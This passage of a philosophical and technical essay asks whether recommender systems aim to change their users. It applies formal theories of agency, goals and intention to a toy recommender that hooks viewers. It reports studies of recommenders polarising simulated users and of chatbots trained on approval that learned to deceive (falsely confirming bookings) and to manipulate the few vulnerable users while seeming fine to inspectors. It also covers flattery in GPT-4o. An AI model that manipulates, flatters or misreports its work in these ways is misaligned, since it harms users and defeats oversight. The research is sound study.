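Once the software has learned that hooked users watch clips for a long time, its estimate for showing a clip to a calm user rises too, because that action leads to the hooked state. The software need not contain anything we would recognise as a plan to hook people. It may contain only a high number for showing clips to calm users, which reflects the extra viewing that follows once they are hooked.

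Suppose the greedy recommender makes its first choice at random, as exploration requires, and picks the clip. The user watches for 8 minutes and becomes hooked. From then on the greedy recommender shows clips, because 20 minutes is more than 5. Its user has seen the same three clips as the planner's user, watched for the same 48 minutes and ended up just as hooked.

The planner showed the first clip in order to hook the user, and would have shown a documentary if clips did not hook anyone. The greedy recommender chose its first clip at random, as an experiment, and would have made the same choice even if clips hooked no one, so hooking the user was a side effect. It did exploit that side effect afterward, since it showed the second and third clips because the user was hooked.

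### What companies have put into use

YouTube published an early example of a planning recommender on a large platform in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018). The software used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward has followed it. Chen and colleagues added up the reward from a user's activity over the next four to ten hours, which is long enough to cover an evening's viewing but not the months over which someone might form a habit. The software had only partial control over what users saw, because it was one of many programs that nominated videos for a separate ranking system to score.

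Its training also limited its planning. YouTube could not let a half-trained system experiment freely on its users, so the software learned mostly from records of what earlier recommenders had shown. Chen and colleagues corrected for those recommenders' tendencies in the choice being evaluated but not in later choices, because correcting whole sequences made the estimates too erratic. A video's credit therefore depended on what the old recommenders had shown after it.

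In the calm and hooked example, suppose the old recommenders had always shown documentaries to hooked users. In their records, starting with a clip would yield 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 minutes, against 30 for starting with a documentary, so the new system would learn to avoid the clip. If the old recommenders had shown clips to hooked users, starting with a clip would yield 48 minutes. A system trained in this way may thus learn to hook users or not, depending on what the old recommenders showed them.

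In live tests on YouTube, one change to the training, which accounted for the site showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. An earlier change nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos nominated less often. But both versions in each test used the same long-term reward, so the results do not show what planning added or whether it changed users. In a 2019 talk reported by the New York Times, Minmin Chen said the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending what was familiar. YouTube's spokesman told the newspaper that the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos.

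Greedy recommenders are still the most common kind. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement-learning alternative, describes traditional recommenders as typically greedy, one-step models. Reinforcement learning has become more common since YouTube's experiment, but a system that uses it does not necessarily plan ahead.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained partly by reinforcement learning. It reports that the recommender was handling about a quarter of requests on the company's main app and its lighter version, and had raised the time people spent on them by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. Matveev and colleagues argue, however, that this training makes the recommendations match the scores of a reward model, a separate program that rates recommendations, and does not maximise long-term reward.

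*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. The recommender generates several candidate items for a user, and a fixed "teacher" model scores each one. Training then makes candidates with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If three candidates score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, training promotes the last and demotes the first. This calculation reflects what the user will do later only if the teacher's scores already do. The researchers, some of whom work at Kuaishou, tested the method on public data.

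Pinterest has done roughly the reverse, using supervised learning to look further ahead. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) used records of visits to add up the actions, such as saves and downloads, that people took after opening an image, giving later actions less weight. They trained the ranking software to predict these later actions as well as the immediate response, and to rank images by a weighted sum of the two. Pinterest now uses the approach in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. In one home-feed test, it produced 0.36% more visits in which people did something substantial and about 0.1% more weekly users.

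If such a system had records of calm users who saw a clip and then watched two more, it would learn to predict 48 minutes of viewing from the first clip and rank it above the documentary. A recommender could therefore get users hooked even if its training was supervised.

One of Pinterest's rewards had the stated aim of broadening users' interests. Wang and colleagues doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an image unlike anything in their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The staff set out to change users in this way, so the aim doesn't have to be inferred from the software's behaviour.

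The most literal form of planning is still experimental. Matveev and colleagues trained a second model to predict how a listener would respond to each track, used it to simulate several possible futures, and recommended the track whose future had the highest total predicted response. They tested the method on recorded listening data, with simulated responses.

### Dretske's bird and Butlin's amendment

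When the planner in the example shows the clip, is it *acting* in a sense that the greedy recommender is not? Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets illustrates his theory. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking brings tasty food, so a connection forms between that state and pecking.

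In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets out three conditions that Dretske's theory places on an action. An internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment. The system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state. And it must learn this partly because the state is correlated with the feature. The third condition gives the content of the state a role in explaining the behaviour. If the bird's visual state had not been correlated with red pellets, pecking in that state would not have brought food, and the bird would not have learned to do it.

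These conditions exclude the thermostat, which has the right sort of internal state but did not learn what to do with it. But Butlin points out that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, meets all three. Training gives AlexNet a pattern of internal activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything.

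Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to the value of outputs as means. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions. A bird that learns to lift a lid because there are pellets underneath meets this condition. AlexNet does not, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would not take account of such an effect if there were one.

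| System | Is it an agent, according to Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Training compares each label only with the right answer |
| Q-learning system | Yes | Later rewards raise the estimates for the actions that led to them |
| Bandit algorithm | Generally no | In a standard bandit problem the situation never changes, so there is nothing to gain by influencing it |
| Planner whose programmer supplied the model of the environment | No | It works out means to an end but has not learned them |
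| Q-learning system frozen after training | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| System trained by supervised learning to copy a Q-learning system | No | It learned to match outputs, and their consequences played no part in its own training |

By contrast, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, treat recommenders as agents with goals, much as Cristianini and colleagues later did, and include those that learn by a bandit algorithm. They also note that such a program may find an effective rule of thumb by chance and then exploit it, as the greedy recommender did with the clip.

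The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider one outcome at a time. A bandit algorithm that switches to football when cooking videos stop drawing clicks is steering towards clicks, so in that sense clicks are its goal. Butlin accepts that "goal" has several uses and does not claim to cover them all. But the algorithm does not steer towards changing its users, even if its choices do change them, because its learning never connects a choice with the state that choice leaves a user in. On whether a recommender aims to alter its users, Butlin's distinction is the more informative of the two.

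The line between agents and other systems does not always match engineers' labels. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control, another form of reinforcement learning, as enough for agency. It records the total reward that followed each action in each state, averages the results and then favors the actions with the highest averages. It keeps no record of how an action led to reward. Pinterest's ranking software learns similarly, from the engagement that followed each image. If Monte Carlo control is enough, Pinterest's supervised system plausibly counts as an agent too, while a recommender that uses reinforcement learning only to match a teacher's scores for single items probably does not.

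### How much should history matter?

On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to be, so one system can be an agent while another that behaves identically is not. Daniel Dennett raised a related objection to Dretske, asking why the connection between state and behaviour must be learned when evolution or a designer could have produced the same one. Butlin admits that there is more to say. One reason for requiring learning is that otherwise plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for instance, change colour at the height of summer, presumably because something inside the plant registers the season.

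Philosophers test theories of this kind with "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman is not yet an agent, because it has no past, even though it behaves like an ordinary adult. His best argument is that it is hard to distinguish AlexNet from a trained Q-learning system with a theory based only on what a system is doing now. Both turn an input into an output without much reasoning in the moment, but they differ in why they have their dispositions.

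This is a good argument about explanation. Training explains why the recommender showed a calm user an outrage clip, and there would be no such explanation if a swamp recommender showed the same clip. But three variations on the calm and hooked example suggest that having a goal involves more than history.

In one version, a programmer types the table of viewing times into a planner, which calculates that the clip should come first. On Butlin's view, this planner is not an agent because it learned nothing. It would be one if it had learned the same table from experience and done the same calculation. But both versions represent the hooked state and choose the clip because it leads there, so it is hard to see how only one of them could be hooking the user on purpose.

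In another case, engineers train a new recommender to copy the planner's choices. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, because its training did not take the consequences of its choices into account. But the copy shows clips to calm users only because the original learned that doing so leads to more reward. On Ruth Millikan's account, functions are preserved through copying, so the copied rule's function could be to hook users. The case is realistic, since engineers often train one recommender on another's scores. A teacher that had learned to value hooked users could pass that preference on to a student that never received a delayed reward.

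In the last variation, the planner is frozen before people grow tired of outrage and clips stop hooking them. A planner that was still learning would discover this and return to documentaries. The frozen one would keep showing clips to calm users, losing two minutes each time. It has the right history, but it no longer adjusts as something steering towards longer viewing should.

So a recommender's history may determine what its behaviour is for, but not what it is steering towards now. In most working systems the two are the same, because companies retrain their recommenders all the time.

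### Incentives and influence diagrams

Researchers in AI safety have a way of asking, before anyone trains a system, whether it would gain by changing its users. A causal influence diagram shows the system's decisions, the facts about the world that matter and the rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. For the planner, one of the routes through the diagram is

first choice → user's state → later viewing time

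A system has an *instrumental control incentive* for anything that lies on a path from its decision to its reward. The planner has one for the user's state. The greedy recommender operates in the same world and affects users in the same way, but it has no such incentive. The only reward in its diagram is the viewing time of the current video, and no path to that reward runs through the user's later state.

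*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies such diagrams to news and social media. It argues that a user's opinions need their own place in the diagram, separate from the record of clicks. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender's records of the two are identical, though only Alice is likely to click on an article about federal politics. Reading can change what Alice and Bob care about, which affects their later clicks, so a system that maximises total clicks has an incentive to control their opinions.

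An incentive in this sense does not specify the direction of influence. If hooked users watched *less*, the route would still exist, but the planner would gain by keeping people calm. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a system has an instrumental goal only if the influence would also raise its expected reward.

Even when a system has an incentive to hook people, it may never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists some reasons software might not follow an incentive, including too little data, too little training and getting stuck on a policy that is only decent. For example, a planner can't learn to hook people with outrage clips if its training records contain none. A system can also hook people without an incentive to do so, as the greedy recommender did with its user.

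Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering" *learnable* when the instrumental goal exists, and *exploited* when it has affected what the system learned. To check for exploitation, one compares the policy the system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The planner exploits tampering, because it would have learned to show calm users documentaries if clips hooked nobody. The greedy recommender does not, because it would have learned to show them documentaries either way. Formal definitions of agency and intention also rely on such comparisons.

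### Experiments with simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested their idea on five simulated users. A Q-learning system made 30 recommendations to one user at a time, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers also programmed partisan users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the opposing side.

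The system learned a policy with roughly three stages. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what type of user it had. It then mostly showed right-wing articles, though these users seldom clicked on them. For the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles to the users, who had by then become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, on whom this strategy had no effect, it recommended what the user already liked. The same stages appeared with users who were not included in training.

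This is the clip strategy, which a learning algorithm found without anyone describing it. It earned little more reward than a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system settled on tampering when a gentler policy would have done nearly as well. But about three of those ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised partisans a little by accident, just as the greedy recommender accidentally hooked its user.

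The simulation's weak point is its programmed user. The assumption that opposing views polarise people rests partly on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared messages from the other side. Republicans became markedly more conservative, but the change among Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos on a purpose-built site and slanted the recommendations. They found little effect on people's political views, at least in the short term. The simulation is good evidence that a planner will find and use a way to influence users if one exists, but it doesn't show how many ways there are to influence real people.

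In "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and two co-authors asked whether a company could detect such a policy before launching it. They simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender showed them, and trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. Recommenders trained over long horizons had an incentive to push users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. When the researchers penalised shifts outside a range they defined as safe, the recommenders avoided manipulating users and still got engagement.

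It is hard to decide what is safe. One option is to judge every recommendation by the user's original preferences. In the calm and hooked example, a clip would then always count for 8 minutes, and the planner would show three documentaries. But people also change for good reasons. Someone who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her old preference for cookery. Carroll and his co-authors instead used an estimate of how preferences would have developed without the recommender's interference. This is a better standard in principle, but nobody can observe those preferences directly.

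### Selection can plan on behalf of a greedy system

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" (2020) that training only greedy recommenders may not be enough to avoid all this. They devised a simple game with two moves. The first gives a slightly higher reward now, and the second raises the reward in the next round. A learner trained to maximize only the current round's reward should always choose the first. The researchers then applied population-based training, which engineers use to find good settings. They trained several such learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The copying depended on results over many rounds, so it favoured learners that chose the second move, and the population sometimes came to choose it.

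They found a similar effect in a simulation of content recommendation, where a strong outer layer of selection improved the learners' performance partly by changing the users. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the learners were unlike the most advanced recommenders. But the logic applies to any kind of learner whenever companies test rival versions of a recommender and keep the winner.

Suppose that one greedy version never experiments and gets 30 minutes from each calm user. Another chooses its first video at random. Half its users see a documentary first and then two more, for 30 minutes in total, and the other half see a clip first and watch for 48 minutes. The average is 39 minutes, so the company keeps the second version. Neither version planned anything, and the company's staff may know nothing about hooked users. But the second version is there partly because it hooks people, so hooking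 them is part of its function in Larry Wright's sense.

Krueger and his co-authors also found a remedy that worked in their game. They moved the learners between environments so that none kept the benefits of its own earlier influence. A company could similarly reshuffle users regularly among the versions it is testing. If one version hooked its users, many of them would then be moved to other versions. This would also make it harder to measure long-term benefits that the company had good reason to want.

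### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots can also learn from user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to win the approval of users simulated by another language model. The settings included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. One told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. A booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

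Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else. An inspector who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. The researchers also tried mixing in safety training and having another model filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

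As with the five partisans, the researchers had decided in advance that some users would reward bad answers. OpenAI soon provided evidence from real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

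OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. There is better evidence that people reward flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

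A model can learn to flatter without planning ahead, because users approve of flattery immediately, just as the ten minutes they spend on a documentary are counted immediately. Users' stronger conviction and their wish to come back could be side effects of pleasing them. These effects would become means to an end if a company also trained the model on how often users returned.

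## Formal tests for goals and intentions, applied to a recommender

In the calm and hooked example, calm users watch documentaries for 10 minutes and outrage clips for 8. Once a clip has hooked them, they watch documentaries for 5 minutes and clips for 20. Over three choices, the greedy recommender gets 30 minutes by showing documentaries, and the planner gets 48 by showing clips. Several definitions of agency, goals and intention are exact enough to apply to both recommenders with simple arithmetic. The results mostly agree, but each depends on choices the tester has to make.

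### Changing what the clips do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

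To apply this, one has to separate what happens on a single occasion from the rules that govern what happens. Let h be the rule by which videos change users, and v the rule by which users in each state watch videos. Both affect what training produces, so we can write the resulting policy as π(h, v). In a simplified version of Kenton and colleagues' notation, the system is trying to influence users' states if there is some other rule h′ for which

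π(h, v) ≠ π(h′, v)

In words, the policy would be different if videos changed users differently and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose that clips no longer hook anyone. Three clips now bring in 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 minutes and three documentaries still bring in 30, so the planner switches to documentaries once its developers retrain it. The greedy recommender was already showing documentaries and keeps showing them.

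Now suppose that clips hook users again, but hooked users watch each one for only 4 minutes. This time both recommenders adapt and would show documentaries to anyone already hooked, because hooked users now watch documentaries for longer than clips. The planner also stops hooking calm users, since starting with a clip would yield only 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 minutes.

The greedy recommender is therefore an agent by this definition, but it steers towards viewing time for the current video, not towards any state of the user. This would be true even if it hooked everybody. If calm users grew bored with documentaries and watched them for only 7 minutes, the greedy recommender would show everyone clips, which calm users watch for 8 minutes, and its users would end up as hooked as the planner's. The two recommenders would behave differently in this case if documentaries hooked users and clips did not. The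 planner would start with a documentary, for a total of 7 + 20 + 20 = 47 minutes, and the greedy recommender would still start with a clip.

The same method can show whether the planner hooks users as an end or as a means. If hooked users watched everything for exactly as long as calm users do, the planner would show documentaries whether or not clips hooked anyone. It therefore aims to get users hooked only because hooked users watch more.

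Experiments like these mostly have to take place in simulations, because nobody can change how clips affect real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation came close to such an experiment, since their system did not use its polarising strategy on the one user it could not polarise.

### How much of the process to include

These results depend on the developers retraining the planner after each change. A planner frozen after training would keep showing clips that no longer hooked anyone. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a trained policy is generally not an agent on its own, although the policy together with its training process is. They treat the thermostat the same way. If the heater cooled the room instead, the thermostat on the wall would carry on as before, but designers who knew this would have built a different one. Butlin, by contrast, counts a frozen system as an agent if it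 learned from the consequences of its outputs.

Once the test takes into account the process that produced a recommender, someone has to decide how much of that process to include. The company described earlier kept a greedy recommender with a random first choice because it got more viewing than the version without one. If clips hooked no one, the random version would average 29 minutes of viewing and the other 30, so the company would drop the random version. The company's testing therefore adapts to what clips do to users, although neither version does. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the software and the testing together are trying to influence users' states, even if nobody at the company knows that users are getting hooked.

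Kenton and colleagues use the definition to criticise a proposed safeguard. Other researchers had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing real users. An influence diagram of this setup contains no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But companies usually build such a model from records of past users. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the records would have been different, and so would the model and the policy. So the recommender may still adapt to how people change, even though the diagram doesn't show this.

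The goal this definition identifies also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model of the planner. If the model included users' states but left out viewing time, the same procedure would identify getting users hooked as the planner's final goal.

### Goals as predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it pursues a particular goal, and the other assumes that it acts at random:

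MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the system's action, n is the number of actions available, Σ sums over the system's choices, and E averages over its actual behaviour. The term π_β(d) is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal with competence β takes that action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at very high β it nearly always picks the best action. Taking the maximum over β allows for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly.

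Their example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guesses, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

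The recommenders make three such choices, so their maximum is 2.08. Their scores depend on the candidate goal:

| Candidate goal | Greedy recommender | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time for the current video, taking each choice separately | 2.08 | 1.07 |
| Total viewing time over the three choices | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| The user's state | 2.08 (keeping users calm) | 0.69 (hooking them) |

In the first two rows, each recommender scores highest on the quantity it maximises, as one would hope. The third row is more awkward, because the greedy recommender gets a perfect score for keeping users calm although its objective doesn't include calmness. It shows documentaries because they get more immediate watch time from calm users, and documentaries also happen to leave users calm. The planner's score for hooking is low because only its first choice affects whether the user is hooked.

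The measure also cannot separate the two recommenders when calm users are bored with documentaries. Both then show three clips and score 2.08 for both current and total viewing time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations that arise while a system runs. They suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might separate real goals from those that merely fit the system's behaviour. But they object that Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can change if someone writes the same causal model without separate variables for its rules. Intervening is still the better guide to the question of hooking, because without it a side effect that always accompanies the goal looks like a goal.

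MacDermott and colleagues also consider cases where nobody knows what the goal might be, such as a recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence users' preferences in an unknown direction. They test a whole class of goals and report the highest score. The class has to exclude goals about the system's own actions, because otherwise any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

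Doing well at an easy goal is weak evidence of pursuing it. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a target square while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because many other policies would also have reached it. The highest score for any goal stayed at about 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares, which fitted a narrower goal than the one it had been given. Similarly, almost any feed keeps some users watching for a few minutes, so doing this is little evidence of a feed's goal.

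### Intention as a reason that could disappear

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

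Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already put this idea into symbols. They describe an agent by its beliefs about causes and effects and by its utility, a number for how good each outcome is for the agent. An agent that does a intends to affect an outcome O if, for some alternative a′,

E[utility of a] ≤ E[utility of a′, with O fixed as a would leave it]

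The inequality holds when some alternative becomes at least as good as a once the agent can have the outcome without doing a. Where several outcomes together provide the reason, O is the smallest set that makes the inequality true, which excludes side effects. For the agent to intend a *particular* result, such as the patient's survival and not just some effect on whether the patient lives, the definition also requires that the agent thinks the result is possible and that no other possible result would be better for the agent.

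If we treat total viewing time as the planner's utility, starting with a clip is worth 48. If the user were certain to be hooked after the first video, whichever video it was, starting with a documentary would be worth 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, and the planner would no longer have a reason to show the clip. By this definition, the planner therefore intends to hook the user.

The greedy recommender shows clips to calm users only in the version where documentaries bore them. Fixing the outcome does not change this choice, because its utility is the viewing time of the current video and the clip still scores 8 against 7, so hooking is a side effect. If the recommender shows a clip in the original version as a random experiment, showing the clip is not even an intended action, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended action to be at least as good as every alternative the agent had.

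What the planner intends by showing the first clip depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a documentary, it intends only to hook the user. If the alternative is showing nothing, it also intends the 8 minutes of viewing, because even if the user would get hooked anyway, showing nothing would be worth only 0 + 20 + 20 = 40, and the planner would still prefer the clip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a man who chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is unemployment, he intends both results, but if it is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

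The choice of variables also affects what an agent counts as intending. In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but does not intend his death. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. The same difficulty arises for the planner if hooked users lose sleep. If "hooked" and "tired" are separate variables, the planner does not intend to tire anyone, but if they are combined into "up all night watching", it does. This is the old problem of closeness again, and the formula does not solve it, because the result depends on how the modeller chooses the variables.

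Ward and colleagues revise the definition so that an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. Their example is a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content to a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The recommender is rewarded whether the user is watching or asleep, but it cannot make the user fall asleep. On their definition, it intends the user to watch only in the cases where its choice of content affects whether they do. They show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular result gets this backwards. If the user being asleep is the best result for the recommender, that is the only result it intends, even though it cannot influence whether the user sleeps. Ward and colleagues' definition suits real feeds better, since some users would become hooked whatever the feed showed them.

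They also offer a version that needs no access to the system's beliefs or utility. The tester makes the outcome certain, lets the system adapt, and observes whether its behaviour changes. The retrained planner would count as intending the outcome, because it would switch from the clip to the documentary. The two versions give the same answer for a system that always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems may not meet these conditions. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, naming the explosive led it to recognise what was being requested, or to weigh helpfulness and harm differently.

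### Foresight and side effects in criminal law

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) starts from criminal law instead. Under its most basic definition, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

A planner that contains the table of viewing times and can identify which users are hooked meets all four conditions. A Q-learning planner may fail the third, because it need not forecast that clips will hook anyone. Carroll and colleagues note that it is hard to establish what such systems foresee, because any model of the world they have is implicit. Ashton's definition nearly reverses Butlin's verdict that only the Q-learning planner of the two is an agent, because it depends on what the system can foresee when it acts,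 while Butlin's depends on how the system came to act that way.

Criminal law also recognises oblique intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. The standard example is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they will if his plan works. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), also by Ashton, adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. Ashton expects algorithms to cause crimes more often as side effects than as aims, so oblique intent could matter more for software than direct intent does. The greedy recommender would still not have oblique intent, because it does not forecast its users' states. An engineer who knew that clips hook people and left the recommender running would be a better candidate.

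All these definitions of intention assume that the system has something like a utility. Treating viewing time as the planner's utility is a reasonable way to predict its behavior, but it does not show that the planner wants people to watch. The definitions also leave out much of what Bratman meant by an intention. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, not intentions for the future. They argue that their account still includes commitment, because an agent that chooses a whole policy has also settled its later actions. But a planner that recalculates before every video shows the second clip because it is now the best choice, not because it decided to earlier. It has a reason for hooking the user, but not the kind of settled plan the Internet Research Agency had.

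### Which goal?

Even if a recommender clearly steers towards something, it can be hard to say what. If every minute of viewing earns the same amount from advertising, revenue and viewing time rank every choice identically. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also gives them the same score, because multiplying a goal by a constant does not change its score. Clicks will often fit the recommender's behaviour nearly as well, because people have to click on a video before they can watch it.

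Some of these candidates are easy to separate. A long video without advertisements gives viewing time but no revenue, and a misleading headline gives clicks but little viewing. A recommender that chose videos to keep its prediction errors low would show a video that everyone is certain to skip, because the skip is easy to predict. The greedy recommender would not show that video, so it is not choosing videos for low prediction error, even though training reduces that error and hooked users may be easier to predict.

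A trained system may have learned a goal other than the objective its developers chose, so the objective alone doesn't tell us the system's goal. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the agent instead, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin, though nobody could have told the two agents apart on the original levels.

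According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must be able to design new environments, and the agent must see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to each new environment. The paper casts doubt on whether these assumptions hold for agents built on language models. A commercial recommender is unlikely to meet them either.

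Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most persuasive argument is that for every goal, one can describe a slightly more specific one that fits the same behaviour. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They infer that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

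They also argue that the usual diagrams assume a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it strategically. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become impractical. The same problem arises in a real feed, where video makers study what the recommender promotes. This may make a goal hard to measure, but it does not show that the recommender has none.

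Looking inside the system did not help in their own experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals leave no internal trace, because the networks were very simple and another way of reading them might have worked.

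*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to the worry that attributing goals is only interpretation. A measure such as MacDermott and colleagues' makes the interpretation explicit, because anyone who uses it has to state the candidate goals. The paper concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour is close to what maximising some goal would produce, not that this goal is the system's own.

The reply is enough for most purposes. People choose which goals to compare, but whether the planner drops the clip when clips stop hooking users depends on the planner. Dennett likewise held that an observer chooses the intentional stance but not whether it works. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail does mean that claims about goals are best put as comparisons. We can show that a recommender steers towards viewing time rather than clicks, but not that "viewing time" is the only correct description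 of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

### A score for intention-like behaviour

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test to help decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. Evaluators score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without instructions), temporal commitment and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). In their hypothetical example, a system that drafts contracts, revises clauses unprompted and anticipates legal risks scores about 3.0, which is level 3. They suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

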